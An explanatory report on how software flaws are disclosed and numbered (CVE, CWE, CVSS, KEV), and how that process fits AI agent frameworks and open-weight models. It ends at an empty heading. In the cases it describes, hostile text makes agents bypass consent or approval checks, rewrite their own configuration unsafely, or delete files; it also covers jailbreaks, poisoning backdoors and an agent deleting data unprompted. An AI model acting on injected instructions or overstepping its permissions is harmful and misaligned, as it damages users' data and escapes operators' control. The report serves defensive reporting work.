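# Vulnerability disclosure for open AI agent frameworks and open-weight models

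## How software flaws are reported, numbered and tracked

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting security weaknesses in software, usually first to those who can fix them and then to everyone who runs the software. Software developers have done this for decades, and shared institutions now support it. The best known is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list that has given standard numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities since 1999. Companies, governments and researchers use these numbers to confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

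This system now also handles two newer kinds of software, agent frameworks and open-weight models, but neither fits it well. An agent framework is software that lets a language model use tools, run commands and act on a user's accounts or machine. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps and can read files or execute commands for its owner. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights") its developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025, and anyone with a copy can keep running or retraining it without asking DeepSeek.

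### One bug, from discovery to patch

An invented case illustrates the ordinary process. A small open-source program lets public libraries take room bookings over the web. A security researcher finds that the program runs whatever a visitor types in the search box as a database command, so a stranger can read, alter or erase every booking.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program looks for someone who can fix it and writes to them privately. In an open-source project, that person is a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project and fixes its flaws, often without pay. A good report names the affected version, lists the steps that trigger the flaw and explains what an attacker would gain. The maintainer then checks the report by following the same steps on a clean copy. If the attack works, the two agree on an embargo, a period when both keep the flaw private while the maintainer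 prepares a fix.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, with an agreed time for the fix. It rests largely on convention. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list an embargo and an agreed publication date among the common elements of a disclosure policy, but the programme does not require any particular policy. Governments encourage the practice. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes, according to Jamison's *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026).

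While the flaw is being fixed, the maintainer or the researcher asks a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for a CVE ID, the standard public number for one vulnerability. A CNA is an organisation that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope. Many large software companies are CNAs and number the flaws in their own products. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must judge whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the body must direct another CNA to assign the ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The CVE Program tells CNAs to assign IDs whether or not a fix is available.

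On the agreed day, the maintainer releases a fixed version and an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions are vulnerable and what to install. For projects hosted on the code-hosting site GitHub, this is usually a GitHub advisory, which has its own identifier beginning with GHSA and may also have a CVE ID. The CNA should publish the CVE record, the entry that describes the vulnerability, within 24 hours of making the ID public, and must do so within 72 hours. The record must cite at least one public reference, published either earlier or at the same time.

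From here the warning spreads mostly automatically. A new record typically appears in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) within an hour, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database. Libraries that use a vulnerability scanner, a program that compares installed software with databases of this kind, get an alert. An administrator at each library then has to install the new version. NIST notes that neither MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE system, nor the CNAs help with patching. Attackers can read the advisory too, so publication increases the risk to libraries that don't update.

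### Who assigns the numbers

CISA funds the CVE system and MITRE runs it, but the future of this arrangement is now disputed. The CVE Board sets strategy and rules, while MITRE, as the Board's Secretariat, maintains the infrastructure.

Under the Board are two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE, each with its own branch of the system. MITRE (2023) defines a Root as an organisation that recruits, trains and governs CNAs within a particular scope. CISA's branch has one further Root, for industrial control systems. MITRE's has Google, Red Hat, Thales Group, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE and the Japanese response centre JPCERT/CC, and the CVE Program has since added ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CNAs under these Roots assign the IDs and write the records. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role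 in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They include software companies, open-source foundations, national response teams and firms that run bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws).

When a product falls outside every other CNA's scope, a CNA of last resort assigns the ID. MITRE operates one at the top of its own branch. It prefers the supplier to make the request, but will accept one from the finder if the supplier refuses or does not respond. MITRE does not act as a go-between, so the finder and the supplier remain responsible for finding the maintainer, agreeing on a date and following up on the fix. An ordinary CNA that assigns an ID to a flaw in someone else's product should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier. A CNA of last resort may skip this step when resources are short and the supplier is not itself a CNA. As a result, the projects with the least security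 staff get the least help from the CNAs that number their flaws.

Resources for the CVE list are short, and forecasts of how many records would be added in 2026 kept rising. The list held 327,000 records in April. In February, FIRST, an association of incident response teams, expected 50,000 additions for the year. By April, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135, according to Infosecurity Magazine. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports a later forecast of 96,000, with more than 67,000 already published by mid-September, and attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. MITRE also blames "expanded AI capabilities" for most of the year's difficulties.

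### What a CVE ID does not tell you

A CVE ID identifies a flaw but does not indicate its severity. Flaws in hobby projects and major operating systems receive IDs in the same format, and a higher number does not mean a more dangerous flaw. A record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, give the type or cause of the vulnerability (or state that this is not yet known), describe it in English and cite a public source. It should also list the fixed versions, while a severity score is optional. An ID does not prove that everyone accepts the flaw as real. Under the rules, a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision should err on the side of assigning an ID, and a supplier who disagrees can dispute the record afterwards.

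Other systems provide information that the name lacks. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of mistake. The fault in the library program is CWE-89, SQL injection, in which a program lets outside text act as a database command. The CWE label helps a developer understand the error but does not indicate the damage. It also does not identify the program, because thousands of unrelated products have had the same weakness.

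The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable program is the sum of an exploitability part and an impact part, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. Exploitability is 8.22 multiplied by four weights, for how remote the attacker can be, how complex the attack is, what account it needs and whether a victim has to take part. The library bug, which any stranger can exploit over the internet, has an exploitability of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Its impact, with total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker first had to log in with an ordinary account, the account weight would drop from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score would fall to 8.8.

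The base score comes from an exact formula, but its inputs are judgements. It also leaves out a lot, including how sensitive the program's data is and how many attackers, if any, are using the flaw.

Many users see all of this information together in the NVD. The CVE Program's *CVE and NVD Relationship* explains that the NVD, which NIST launched in 2005, is a separate programme from CVE but draws on the CVE list. NIST's staff read the public references, choose a CWE type, supply a CVSS score if nobody has, and attach a standard product name from the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) scheme. The product name matters most for the scanner alert because automated tools use it to match a record to the software on a machine. The staff work only from public material, and NIST now reserves this full analysis for a narrower class of flaws. Records that MITRE issues as the CNA of last resort are likely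 to need the analysis, because MITRE favours covering many vulnerabilities over scoring and classifying each one. It reasons that most of the vulnerabilities it handles are in software with few users.

Unlike these systems, CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue records whether a flaw is in criminal use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but a researcher's demonstration does not. The catalogue had about 1,805 entries in late November 2026, or roughly one for every 200 CVE records, according to the tracking site behind 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*. Absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety,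 because a flaw that lacks a CVE ID or a remedy cannot be listed even if attackers are using it.

On 10 June 2026 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to patch according to real-world risk instead of CVSS severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The order uses four criteria, according to 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome: whether the affected system faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether success gives them partial or complete control. Agencies have three calendar days to patch an exploited flaw on an internet-facing system if the attack can be automated or gives complete control. For less serious cases, they have 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade. In October 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday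 to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until that Thursday to address flaws that attackers were exploiting in the web programming language PHP.

### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

The word "vulnerability" is narrower than it sounds. The CVE Program defines it as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means reading or changing what they should not, or stopping the product from working. In its glossary, the programme also describes a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of a security policy, written or unwritten.

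People who study AI systems needed a wider term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines a flaw in nearly the same words, except that the policy may concern safety or other undesirable effects as well as security. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine therefore has a flaw, even though no attacker is involved.

An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The flaw in the booking program is a vulnerability from the day the maintainer releases the code, but an incident occurs only if somebody uses it to steal the bookings. Incidents also happen without vulnerabilities, as when an agent misreads a legitimate instruction and deletes its owner's photographs. Separate databases collect AI incidents.

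Longpre and colleagues define both hazard and vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguish the terms by who uses them, with safety engineers using the first and security professionals the second. A more useful distinction is that a hazard needs no adversary. An agent with permission to delete files and no confirmation step is a hazard even if everyone who uses it means well. Whether it is also a vulnerability depends on what the project promised and what an outsider could make the agent do. That judgement determines whether it can have a CVE ID, and CNAs may not base the decision solely on the product being AI.

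### What the process takes for granted

The library bug went smoothly because four things were true of it.

The software had an identifiable supplier with the authority to receive the report and change the code. A volunteer agent project may have no security contact, or a single maintainer who has left the project. Published weights have an original developer, who has no control over the copies other people have retrained and redistributed. The same flaw can also affect several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

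The program also had fixed versions, so the advisory could list exactly which releases users should replace. An agent's behaviour can change when the company hosting its underlying model updates that model, even if the agent's version number stays the same. Model weights circulate in compressed, merged and retrained forms under new names, and nobody may have tested which of them inherited the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it before they can fix anything, but most reporting forms in the study asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

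Conventional flaw reporting relied on faults being reproducible, so a maintainer who typed the same string as the finder got the same result. Agents are open to prompt injection, in which text in a model's input, such as a web page it reads, makes it follow an attacker's instructions. An injection that worked for the finder may fail for the maintainer because a model's responses vary from run to run. With open weights, the finder and the developer can at least test the identical file, but a jailbreak (an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse) may still succeed only some of the time or only under certain settings.

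Last, users could install a patch. A volunteer agent project can patch a coding error, but it may have no code change that reliably stops a model from following instructions in hostile text. A developer of open weights can publish a better model but cannot recall copies of the old one that people have already downloaded.

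## Deciding what kind of flaw it is and whether CVE covers it

Before sending a report, a finder has to decide what kind of flaw they've found, because that determines who will accept it. The maintainer of an agent framework may treat a vulnerability as urgent and request a CVE ID. A jailbreak should usually go to the model's developer, through a separate safety channel if there is one. When an agent does damage without any attacker, maintainers may treat it as an ordinary bug, and the only public place to record the harm may be an AI incident database.

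These labels are hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what makes something a vulnerability. Some focus on the mechanism and may conclude that prompt injection is a new kind of problem, since it can work even when all the code runs as intended. Others focus on the outcome, and if a stranger can read private data, they see it as much the same problem whether the attack was SQL injection or prompt injection. The rules for CNAs lean towards the outcome.

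### The test in the CNA rules

Under the CVE Program's rules, a condition or behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. The program gives examples of impact: an attacker gains access, a target becomes less available, or security policy is violated in some other way. A finder can start by writing down what the attack lets an attacker do that they could not do before. For example, a user who persuades their own agent to print a file they could already open has gained no access, but a stranger whose email makes the agent send them that file has gained access to it.

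The policy may be unwritten and therefore open to dispute. Some projects, including OpenClaw, publish a trust model, which lists the users, inputs and components they treat as trusted. A finder should read it first. If a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, CNAs should agree, but there is no matching rule that they should defer when the supplier decides there is none.

Default settings matter for agents because they may have permission to run commands as soon as they are installed. CNAs should treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or causes surprising security behaviour that the documentation does not properly explain. They may decide otherwise when the default is widely known and the documentation is consistently clear about it. If an authorised user makes a well-documented change to the defaults, such as turning off a confirmation step, the result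 should not count as a vulnerability.

Another rule probably excludes most jailbreaks. CNAs should not treat bypassing an inherently imperfect detection or mitigation technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The rules do not mention model refusals, but training a model to refuse harmful requests is imperfect in much the same way as a spam filter. The CVE Program's 2024 rules had a different exception, for a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed. Finders could therefore argue for a CVE ID if a developer had advertised that a model blocked a particular attack and it didn't. Since August 2026, they have had to base the argument on the technique itself. Both versions give their exceptions only as examples, so CNAs keep some discretion.

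General-purpose code written to be malicious is never a vulnerability. But if someone has tampered with a legitimate product, for instance by adding a backdoor, a CNA may treat the altered product as vulnerable.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that model weights should almost never have CVE IDs. The company treats a model as a set of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it. The surrounding code handles sessions, data and file loading, so NVIDIA locates the vulnerabilities there.

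The argument rests on a comparison with databases. In a blind SQL injection, an attacker sends queries that extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database answers every query correctly, and the fault lies in the application that let the attacker send them. NVIDIA sees most attacks on models the same way and proposes two questions for deciding whether a CVE ID is appropriate:

1. Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
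2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it?

NVIDIA's answer to both questions is almost always no. When attackers copy a model's behaviour by querying it, NVIDIA blames the application for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail, such as the raw scores behind each word. When a model reveals its training data, NVIDIA considers this expected behaviour and recommends query monitoring or differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one record. It attributes jailbreaks to an application's failure to detect or contain hostile input. If malicious code runs while a model is loading, the fault is in the framework or the file format, and converting the model to a safer format removes the risk.

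Deliberate poisoning is the exception. An attacker who plants examples in the training data can give a model a backdoor that changes its behavior only when a hidden trigger appears. The poisoned weights are a distinct object that people can track, and NVIDIA accepts that a CVE ID may be useful, though it thinks checking where data and models came from is often better. This exception fits the CNA rule on tampered products fairly well.

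### Whether a model version can need its own ID

The opposing view is that a reproducible fault in a named model version needs an identifier, as any other fault would. Suppose one release of an open-weight model prints a company's working password whenever someone types a certain sentence, and the releases before and after it do not. Anyone with the file can confirm this. By NVIDIA's reasoning, this would be memorisation, which applications should manage with access controls and monitoring. But those controls depend on an operator who controls the attacker's access to the model, and an attacker who downloads open weights can run the model without them.

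The CNA rules give this view some support. They call for an ID whether or not a fix exists, and they encourage one when people other than the supplier have to act. Here the company must change its password, and websites must decide whether to keep hosting the file. NVIDIA's second question is also stricter than the rules, which do not require a vulnerability to be unique to one product. Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE ID, as do products that depend on a function or specification that nobody can use securely.

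Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* likewise calls for building AI vulnerability standards into the CVE system. In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller says that without shared identifiers, findings scatter across blogs and advisories, suppliers use different names for the same problem, and scanners lack the information they need to detect it. Both companies sell security products and would benefit from having more flaws to track. Keller's account is plausible but includes no data on how often defenders miss flaws for this reason.

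For jailbreaks, NVIDIA has the better argument. The rules call for separate IDs when flaws can be fixed independently, and a single ID when the CNA is unsure. A developer can rarely fix one jailbreak prompt without retraining the model in ways that affect others. Thousands of working prompts would therefore tend to end up in one record that people can jailbreak the model. That is probably true of every model, and it gives an administrator nothing to act on. The password and the backdoor are different because each belongs to a particular version, which users can replace. A model-level ID makes sense for faults like those if the finder can show a real loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

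### The playbook that has not appeared

The CVE AI Working Group has been preparing an official answer for more than two years. Keller dates the group's start to August 2024. In January 2025, the CVE Board (2025) recorded that the group was drafting a document on when AI-related flaws should receive CVE IDs, and that once agreed, it would guide messages to CNAs.

By 1 October 2025 the document had become a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. According to the CVE Board minutes (2025), it covered prompt injection and model deserialization bugs, which are flaws in how software unpacks a saved model. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models, a position close to NVIDIA's. The Board discussed the need for precise guidance on how to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. It had not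 decided whether to publish a white paper or a blog post.

The minutes do not give the draft's criteria. Keller reports one early conclusion, that a prompt injection would generally not qualify for a CVE if it only gets past a detection system, but could if it produces a classic security weakness, such as exposing personal data. This account is second-hand but consistent with the rules.

As of December 2026, the group does not appear to have published the playbook. Notes from the CVE Program's July forum on AI (CVE Program, 2026) do not mention it and mainly concern the large number of flaws that people now find with AI tools. Some participants complained about reports that showed no security impact or ignored a product's trust model. The August revision of the CNA rules added no test specific to AI, so each CNA still has to apply the general rules itself.

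### How OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI is the CNA for its own products, and its policy is narrower than the general rules. OpenAI (2025) excludes what it calls model safety vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks finders to report them through other channels. The exclusion depends on the type of behaviour, so it would apply to a jailbreak of OpenAI's published weights as well as to one of ChatGPT.

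OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs to security flaws in software it distributes, including those that require users to do something, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. This makes sense if the purpose of an ID is to get people to install an update, because customers cannot patch OpenAI's servers. It is less useful to customers who want to know whether a leak exposed their data before OpenAI fixed it. The CVE Program allows records for such flaws and has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

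The policy also rules out misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add another layer of defence. Once a flaw is public, a finder who disagrees with one of these exclusions can still take the matter to a Root, because a refusal the supplier announced in advance counts as declining to assign. A serious server-side leak could get an ID this way, but the rule on imperfect detection could still exclude a jailbreak.

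### When prompt injection qualifies

Prompt injection has its own entry, CWE-1427, in the catalogue of weakness types. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* defines it as building prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security firm Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, according to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. Whether a particular case is a vulnerability still depends on what the attacker gains.

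CIRCL lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-hosting platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task tracker. The attacker needed only a low-privilege account. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. Its severity score was 6.4 out of 10, lowered in part by the complexity of the attack. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty. Like a record for a conventional flaw, this one lists a product, the affected versions, a loss of confidentiality and an update.

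A CVE record from August 2026 describes a flaw in an agent framework package, Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. One of its tools runs Python code after asking a human for consent, but a setting called `non_interactive_mode` skips the question. A second tool, which runs other tools in batches, passed that setting along. An attacker could therefore write a prompt that made the agent call the Python tool through the batch tool with the setting switched on, and the code would run on the host machine without anyone's consent. Amazon assigned CVE-2026-78379, scored it 8.1 under CVSS 3.1 and fixed it in version 0.8.5. Because the consent check was in ordinary code, the fix did not require a model that could resist every hostile prompt.

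GCVE listed only 19 records under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026. This probably undercounts prompt injection, because the weakness type is recent and CNAs can choose others. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, gives a broader count. The study used AI agents, some proposing classifications and others criticising them, to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 records (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Of these, about 1,340 (1.05% of all records) were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and about 670 (0.52%) were attacks on AI behaviour itself. The agents then matched the second group to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, and some categories had little coverage.

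Two-thirds of the AI-related records therefore describe ordinary software faults, which seems to support NVIDIA, but the figures only cover flaws that CNAs agreed to give CVE IDs. If CNAs exclude jailbreaks, the CVE list will contain few of them, however common they are. AI agents also classified the records from CVE descriptions that are often brief, and Maugeri recommends that future work use full advisories and stronger models.

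### Five findings classified

**Command injection in an agent** is the easiest case to classify. MCP Calculate Server, a small open-source tool that does mathematics for AI models, passed expressions to Python's `eval()` function, which runs its input as code, so an attacker could execute commands remotely. Version 0.1.1 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-44717. The CVE's title mentions prompt injection, but the flaw would be just as serious if a person had typed the expression. This is a vulnerability, and the report should go privately to the maintainer.

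**Injected text that crosses an approval gate** also qualifies, because the attacker gets an action that the gate should have stopped. Examples include Strands and MoviePilot, an open-source media tool whose agent reads web pages and torrent descriptions. MoviePilot checked commands against a list of dangerous ones, but the model could skip the check by setting a confirmation option itself, and an attacker could use hostile text to make it do so. The security firm VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-77931 to this specific flaw. If the only problem had been a dangerous command missing from the list, the objection about imperfect detection might have applied. The answer is less certain if the user has knowingly turned off approval, since the rules generally exclude well-documented changes by authorised users.

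How to handle **a malicious model file** depends on what went wrong. A file made to attack whoever opens it is malicious code and cannot have a CVE ID, so the finder should ask the hosting site to remove it. If an attacker has altered a legitimate developer's model, a CNA may assign an ID to the altered version. If the loading software runs code hidden in the file when it should only read numbers, the software may have its own vulnerability, which the finder should report to its maintainer.

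**A jailbreak** is a flaw in the wider sense but usually not a CVE vulnerability. The finder should send it to the model's developer as a safety report. If the jailbreak makes a deployed application reveal another customer's records, it has a security impact, which the finder should report separately to whoever runs the application.

**An agent that deletes data unprompted** is the hardest case to classify, because nobody exploited anything. If the agent misjudged its task, the deletion is an incident, and the finder can report the underlying hazard to the maintainer as a bug. A CVE ID is arguably justified if the project promised a confirmation step that did not work, or shipped with a dangerous default that its documentation failed to explain. The classification also changes if an attacker can cause the deletion. CVE-2026-75130 covers such a flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation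 to coding agents. An attacker could plant instructions there that made a connected agent delete files on a user's machine.

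## Reporting a flaw to a volunteer-run agent project

A finder who decides that a flaw in an agent framework is a vulnerability needs to report it to a maintainer who can confirm and fix it. OpenClaw is a useful example because it has received more than a thousand reports and publishes detailed rules for submitting them. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By late August 2026, its repository had about 388,000 stars (GitHub bookmarks), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. The project now has a foundation with employees, and Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, but Steinberger wrote on OpenClaw's blog that most of the maintainers have day jobs. Smaller agent projects usually have much less help.

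### Finding the contact

The first place to look is the project's security policy, usually a file called SECURITY.md in its code repository, which should name a private channel for reports. On GitHub this is often private vulnerability reporting, a form that opens a draft advisory only the finder and the maintainers can see. Sapience AI's *Security Policy*, which covers a small set of OpenClaw add-ons, directs finders to this form and warns them not to open a public issue, because anyone could read it before a fix exists. Sapience AI fixes only the latest version, so a finder with an older release should retest on the current one before reporting the flaw.

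If a project has neither a policy nor a form, the finder may be able to reach a maintainer through the registry that distributes its package, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package's page usually names its maintainers and links to its repository. If that doesn't work, the finder can open a public issue that asks for a private contact and gives no details of the flaw.

Larger projects may have several repositories. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* directs reports about the main program and its apps to one repository, and reports about ClawHub, its marketplace for add-ons, to another. Finders who are unsure can email the project, which will pass the report on.

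### Reading the trust model

OpenClaw runs through a gateway, a program that receives messages and controls the agent's tools. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports "one trust boundary per gateway", meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The security policy recommends a stricter setup of one user per machine and one gateway for that user.

Anyone who can message an agent can use the authority its owner gave it. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) can also read every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. If a finder reports that two colleagues on a shared gateway can read each other's chats, the maintainers will close the report because this behaviour is documented.

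OpenClaw also treats anyone who can edit its configuration files as a trusted operator, and it trusts an installed plugin as much as other code on the machine. It excludes reports about gateways exposed to the public internet, because it intends the web interface for local use only. Prompt injection that bypasses no other control is out of scope, as are unsafe settings that the owner deliberately turned on. The project pays no bounties.

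Finders can also read how the maintainers are supposed to judge reports. skills.sh's *Security Triage*, a copy of OpenClaw's internal instructions, lists four grounds for closing a report: it duplicates a known issue, it is wrong about how the released software behaves, the policy excludes it, or the flaw was fixed before it reached any release. A fix in the development code is not enough to close a report if the latest release is still vulnerable, so finders should test that release even if the flaw seems fixed in the newest code.

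### How the wording on prompt injection changed

The exclusion for prompt injection used to be much broader. The 8 February version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) put only three things out of scope, and one was "Prompt injection attacks", with no qualification. The policy in release 2026.2.22 kept that wording. Read literally, it excluded an injection that escaped the sandbox as well as one that made the agent write a rude email.

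By 24 February, OpenClaw had added a list of common false positives that included "Prompt-injection-only chains without a boundary bypass". This implied that a chain with a bypass might count, but the policy still excluded prompt injection outright further down the page. A later version limited the exclusion to attacks "without a policy/auth/sandbox boundary bypass". It also classed the model as untrusted and listed the boundaries that count: trust in the host and its configuration, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and approvals for running commands. A remark left over in the false-positive list still puts prompt injection out of scope, so a finder who reads only that line could give up too early.

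The maintainers seem to have been more flexible than their early wording suggested. In versions up to 2026.2.2, the integration with the workplace chat service Slack could copy a channel's topic or description into the system prompt, the instructions a model is meant to trust most. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24764* describes this as a flaw that gave attackers another route for prompt injection, with a severity of 3.7 out of 10 and a fix in version 2026.2.3.

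### An injection that crossed an accepted boundary

Advisory GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr is an example of what the narrower wording allows. OpenClaw's agent has a tool for changing the gateway's own configuration. Some settings are harmless for a model to adjust, but others control which commands can run or where credentials go. A guard checked each change against a denylist of protected settings, which developers updated by hand. OpenClaw gained settings faster than the developers updated the list.

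A model that had read injected text could make unsafe changes that survived a restart, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. The changes could affect command execution, network encryption and the operator's own policy controls.

In version 2026.4.23 the maintainers replaced the denylist with an allowlist, so the guard now allows changes only to a few prompt and model settings and to the rules for when the agent responds to a mention. As with the Strands flaw, the fix did not depend on the model resisting injection.

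The maintainers rated the flaw high even though only an owner's agent can use the tool, because the guard is the boundary between the untrusted model and the operator. Its CVSS inputs give a score of 8.8, the same as the library bug would get if the attacker had to log in first. Ten days earlier, the maintainers had published an advisory about other gaps in the same guard, which did not cover the sandbox policy or the gateway's authentication settings. GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists the earlier flaw as medium. The two advisories describe much the same danger, so a finder should not rely too heavily on either rating. OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) dates the later flaw's first public CVE record, from VulnCheck, to 11 May, six days after the advisory.

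### Writing a report the maintainer can use

OpenClaw requires eight items in a report: a title, the severity, the impact, the affected component, steps to reproduce the flaw, a demonstration of the impact, the environment, and advice on a fix. For the fastest handling, finders should also give the exact file, function and lines, and explain why no exclusion applies. They must state that the attack does not depend on hostile operators sharing a gateway.

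A finder reporting the configuration flaw would name the release they tested and its exact commit, which identifies that state of the code. The steps to reproduce the flaw should be as short as possible, perhaps a clean installation, a web page with one hidden instruction, and the setting that the agent changed after reading it. Since an injection may work only some of the time, the finder should also name the model and say how many attempts succeeded.

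How the finder describes the boundary that was crossed may decide whether the maintainers accept the report. Writing that a web page persuaded the agent to change a setting makes the flaw sound like an out-of-scope prompt injection. The finder should instead write that text from an untrusted page got past the guard protecting the operator's settings, and then demonstrate a consequence, such as a command that needed approval before the change and runs without it afterwards.

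The test can leave out the model. A few lines of code can pass a protected setting to the guard and fail if the guard accepts it. Unlike the full attack, this test gives the same result every time, and the maintainers can keep it to catch the mistake if it returns. The finder could then propose the allowlist as a patch. OpenClaw encourages finders to send code changes, but a patch for an undisclosed vulnerability should go with the private report, because a public one would reveal the flaw.

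Speakers at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum also asked for tests, proof that the attack works and, where possible, a patch. Stig Palmquist, a panellist, wanted only the detail a maintainer needs to understand and reproduce the problem, because long AI-generated reports make real findings harder to assess. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that AI tools can inflate severity, and said they may do better when they judge each part of the CVSS score separately. Steinberger would rather read a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" than a perfectly formatted one without substance.

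Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that coordinates AI-assisted reports to open-source maintainers, requires a patch with every report, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This saves maintainers work if the patch is good, but it could exclude people who can demonstrate a flaw but don't know the code well enough to fix it. OpenClaw accepts reports without advice on a fix but gives them lower priority. That seems better suited to a project that wants outsiders to report privately without pay.

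Finders should also search for duplicates. OpenClaw asks them to list any existing advisories that look similar, although outsiders cannot see reports still under embargo.

### Whether the exclusions leave out users' main risk

Projects have a good engineering reason to exclude reports that show only prompt injection. Maintainers already assume that an agent may obey hostile text, and they cannot reliably prevent it. OpenClaw tells operators to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated". Under this approach, useful reports show a failure in the controls around the model.

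But many of those controls are off when someone installs OpenClaw. According to the policy, the sandbox is off by default. The agent can also run commands on the host without asking for approval, which the documentation calls "intentional UX". If an agent with these defaults read a web page with hidden instructions and sent its owner's files to a stranger, OpenClaw's maintainers would probably close a report of the attack, because there was no sandbox to escape and no approval to bypass.

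The excluded attacks are also among those researchers have studied most. MITRE (2026) found direct and indirect prompt injection among the common techniques in its investigations of OpenClaw. One of its cases began in January, when a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet, which the policy also excludes. MITRE's cases do not measure how often ordinary users suffer these attacks, but they are a reason not to dismiss the attacks as unlikely.

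Steinberger's main example of unfair criticism is *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. The complaint about guardrails is fair, but the one about the sandbox is weaker because OpenClaw runs without one by default.

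The exclusion works well for sorting private reports, but it leaves no obvious place to complain about the defaults themselves. A finder who objects to a documented default can argue for a safer one in public, since there is no secret to protect. They could also ask a CNA to treat the default as a vulnerability, but OpenClaw's clear documentation would count against them. Safer settings also have drawbacks. According to GitHub, users complained when the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace.

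### How many reports maintainers receive

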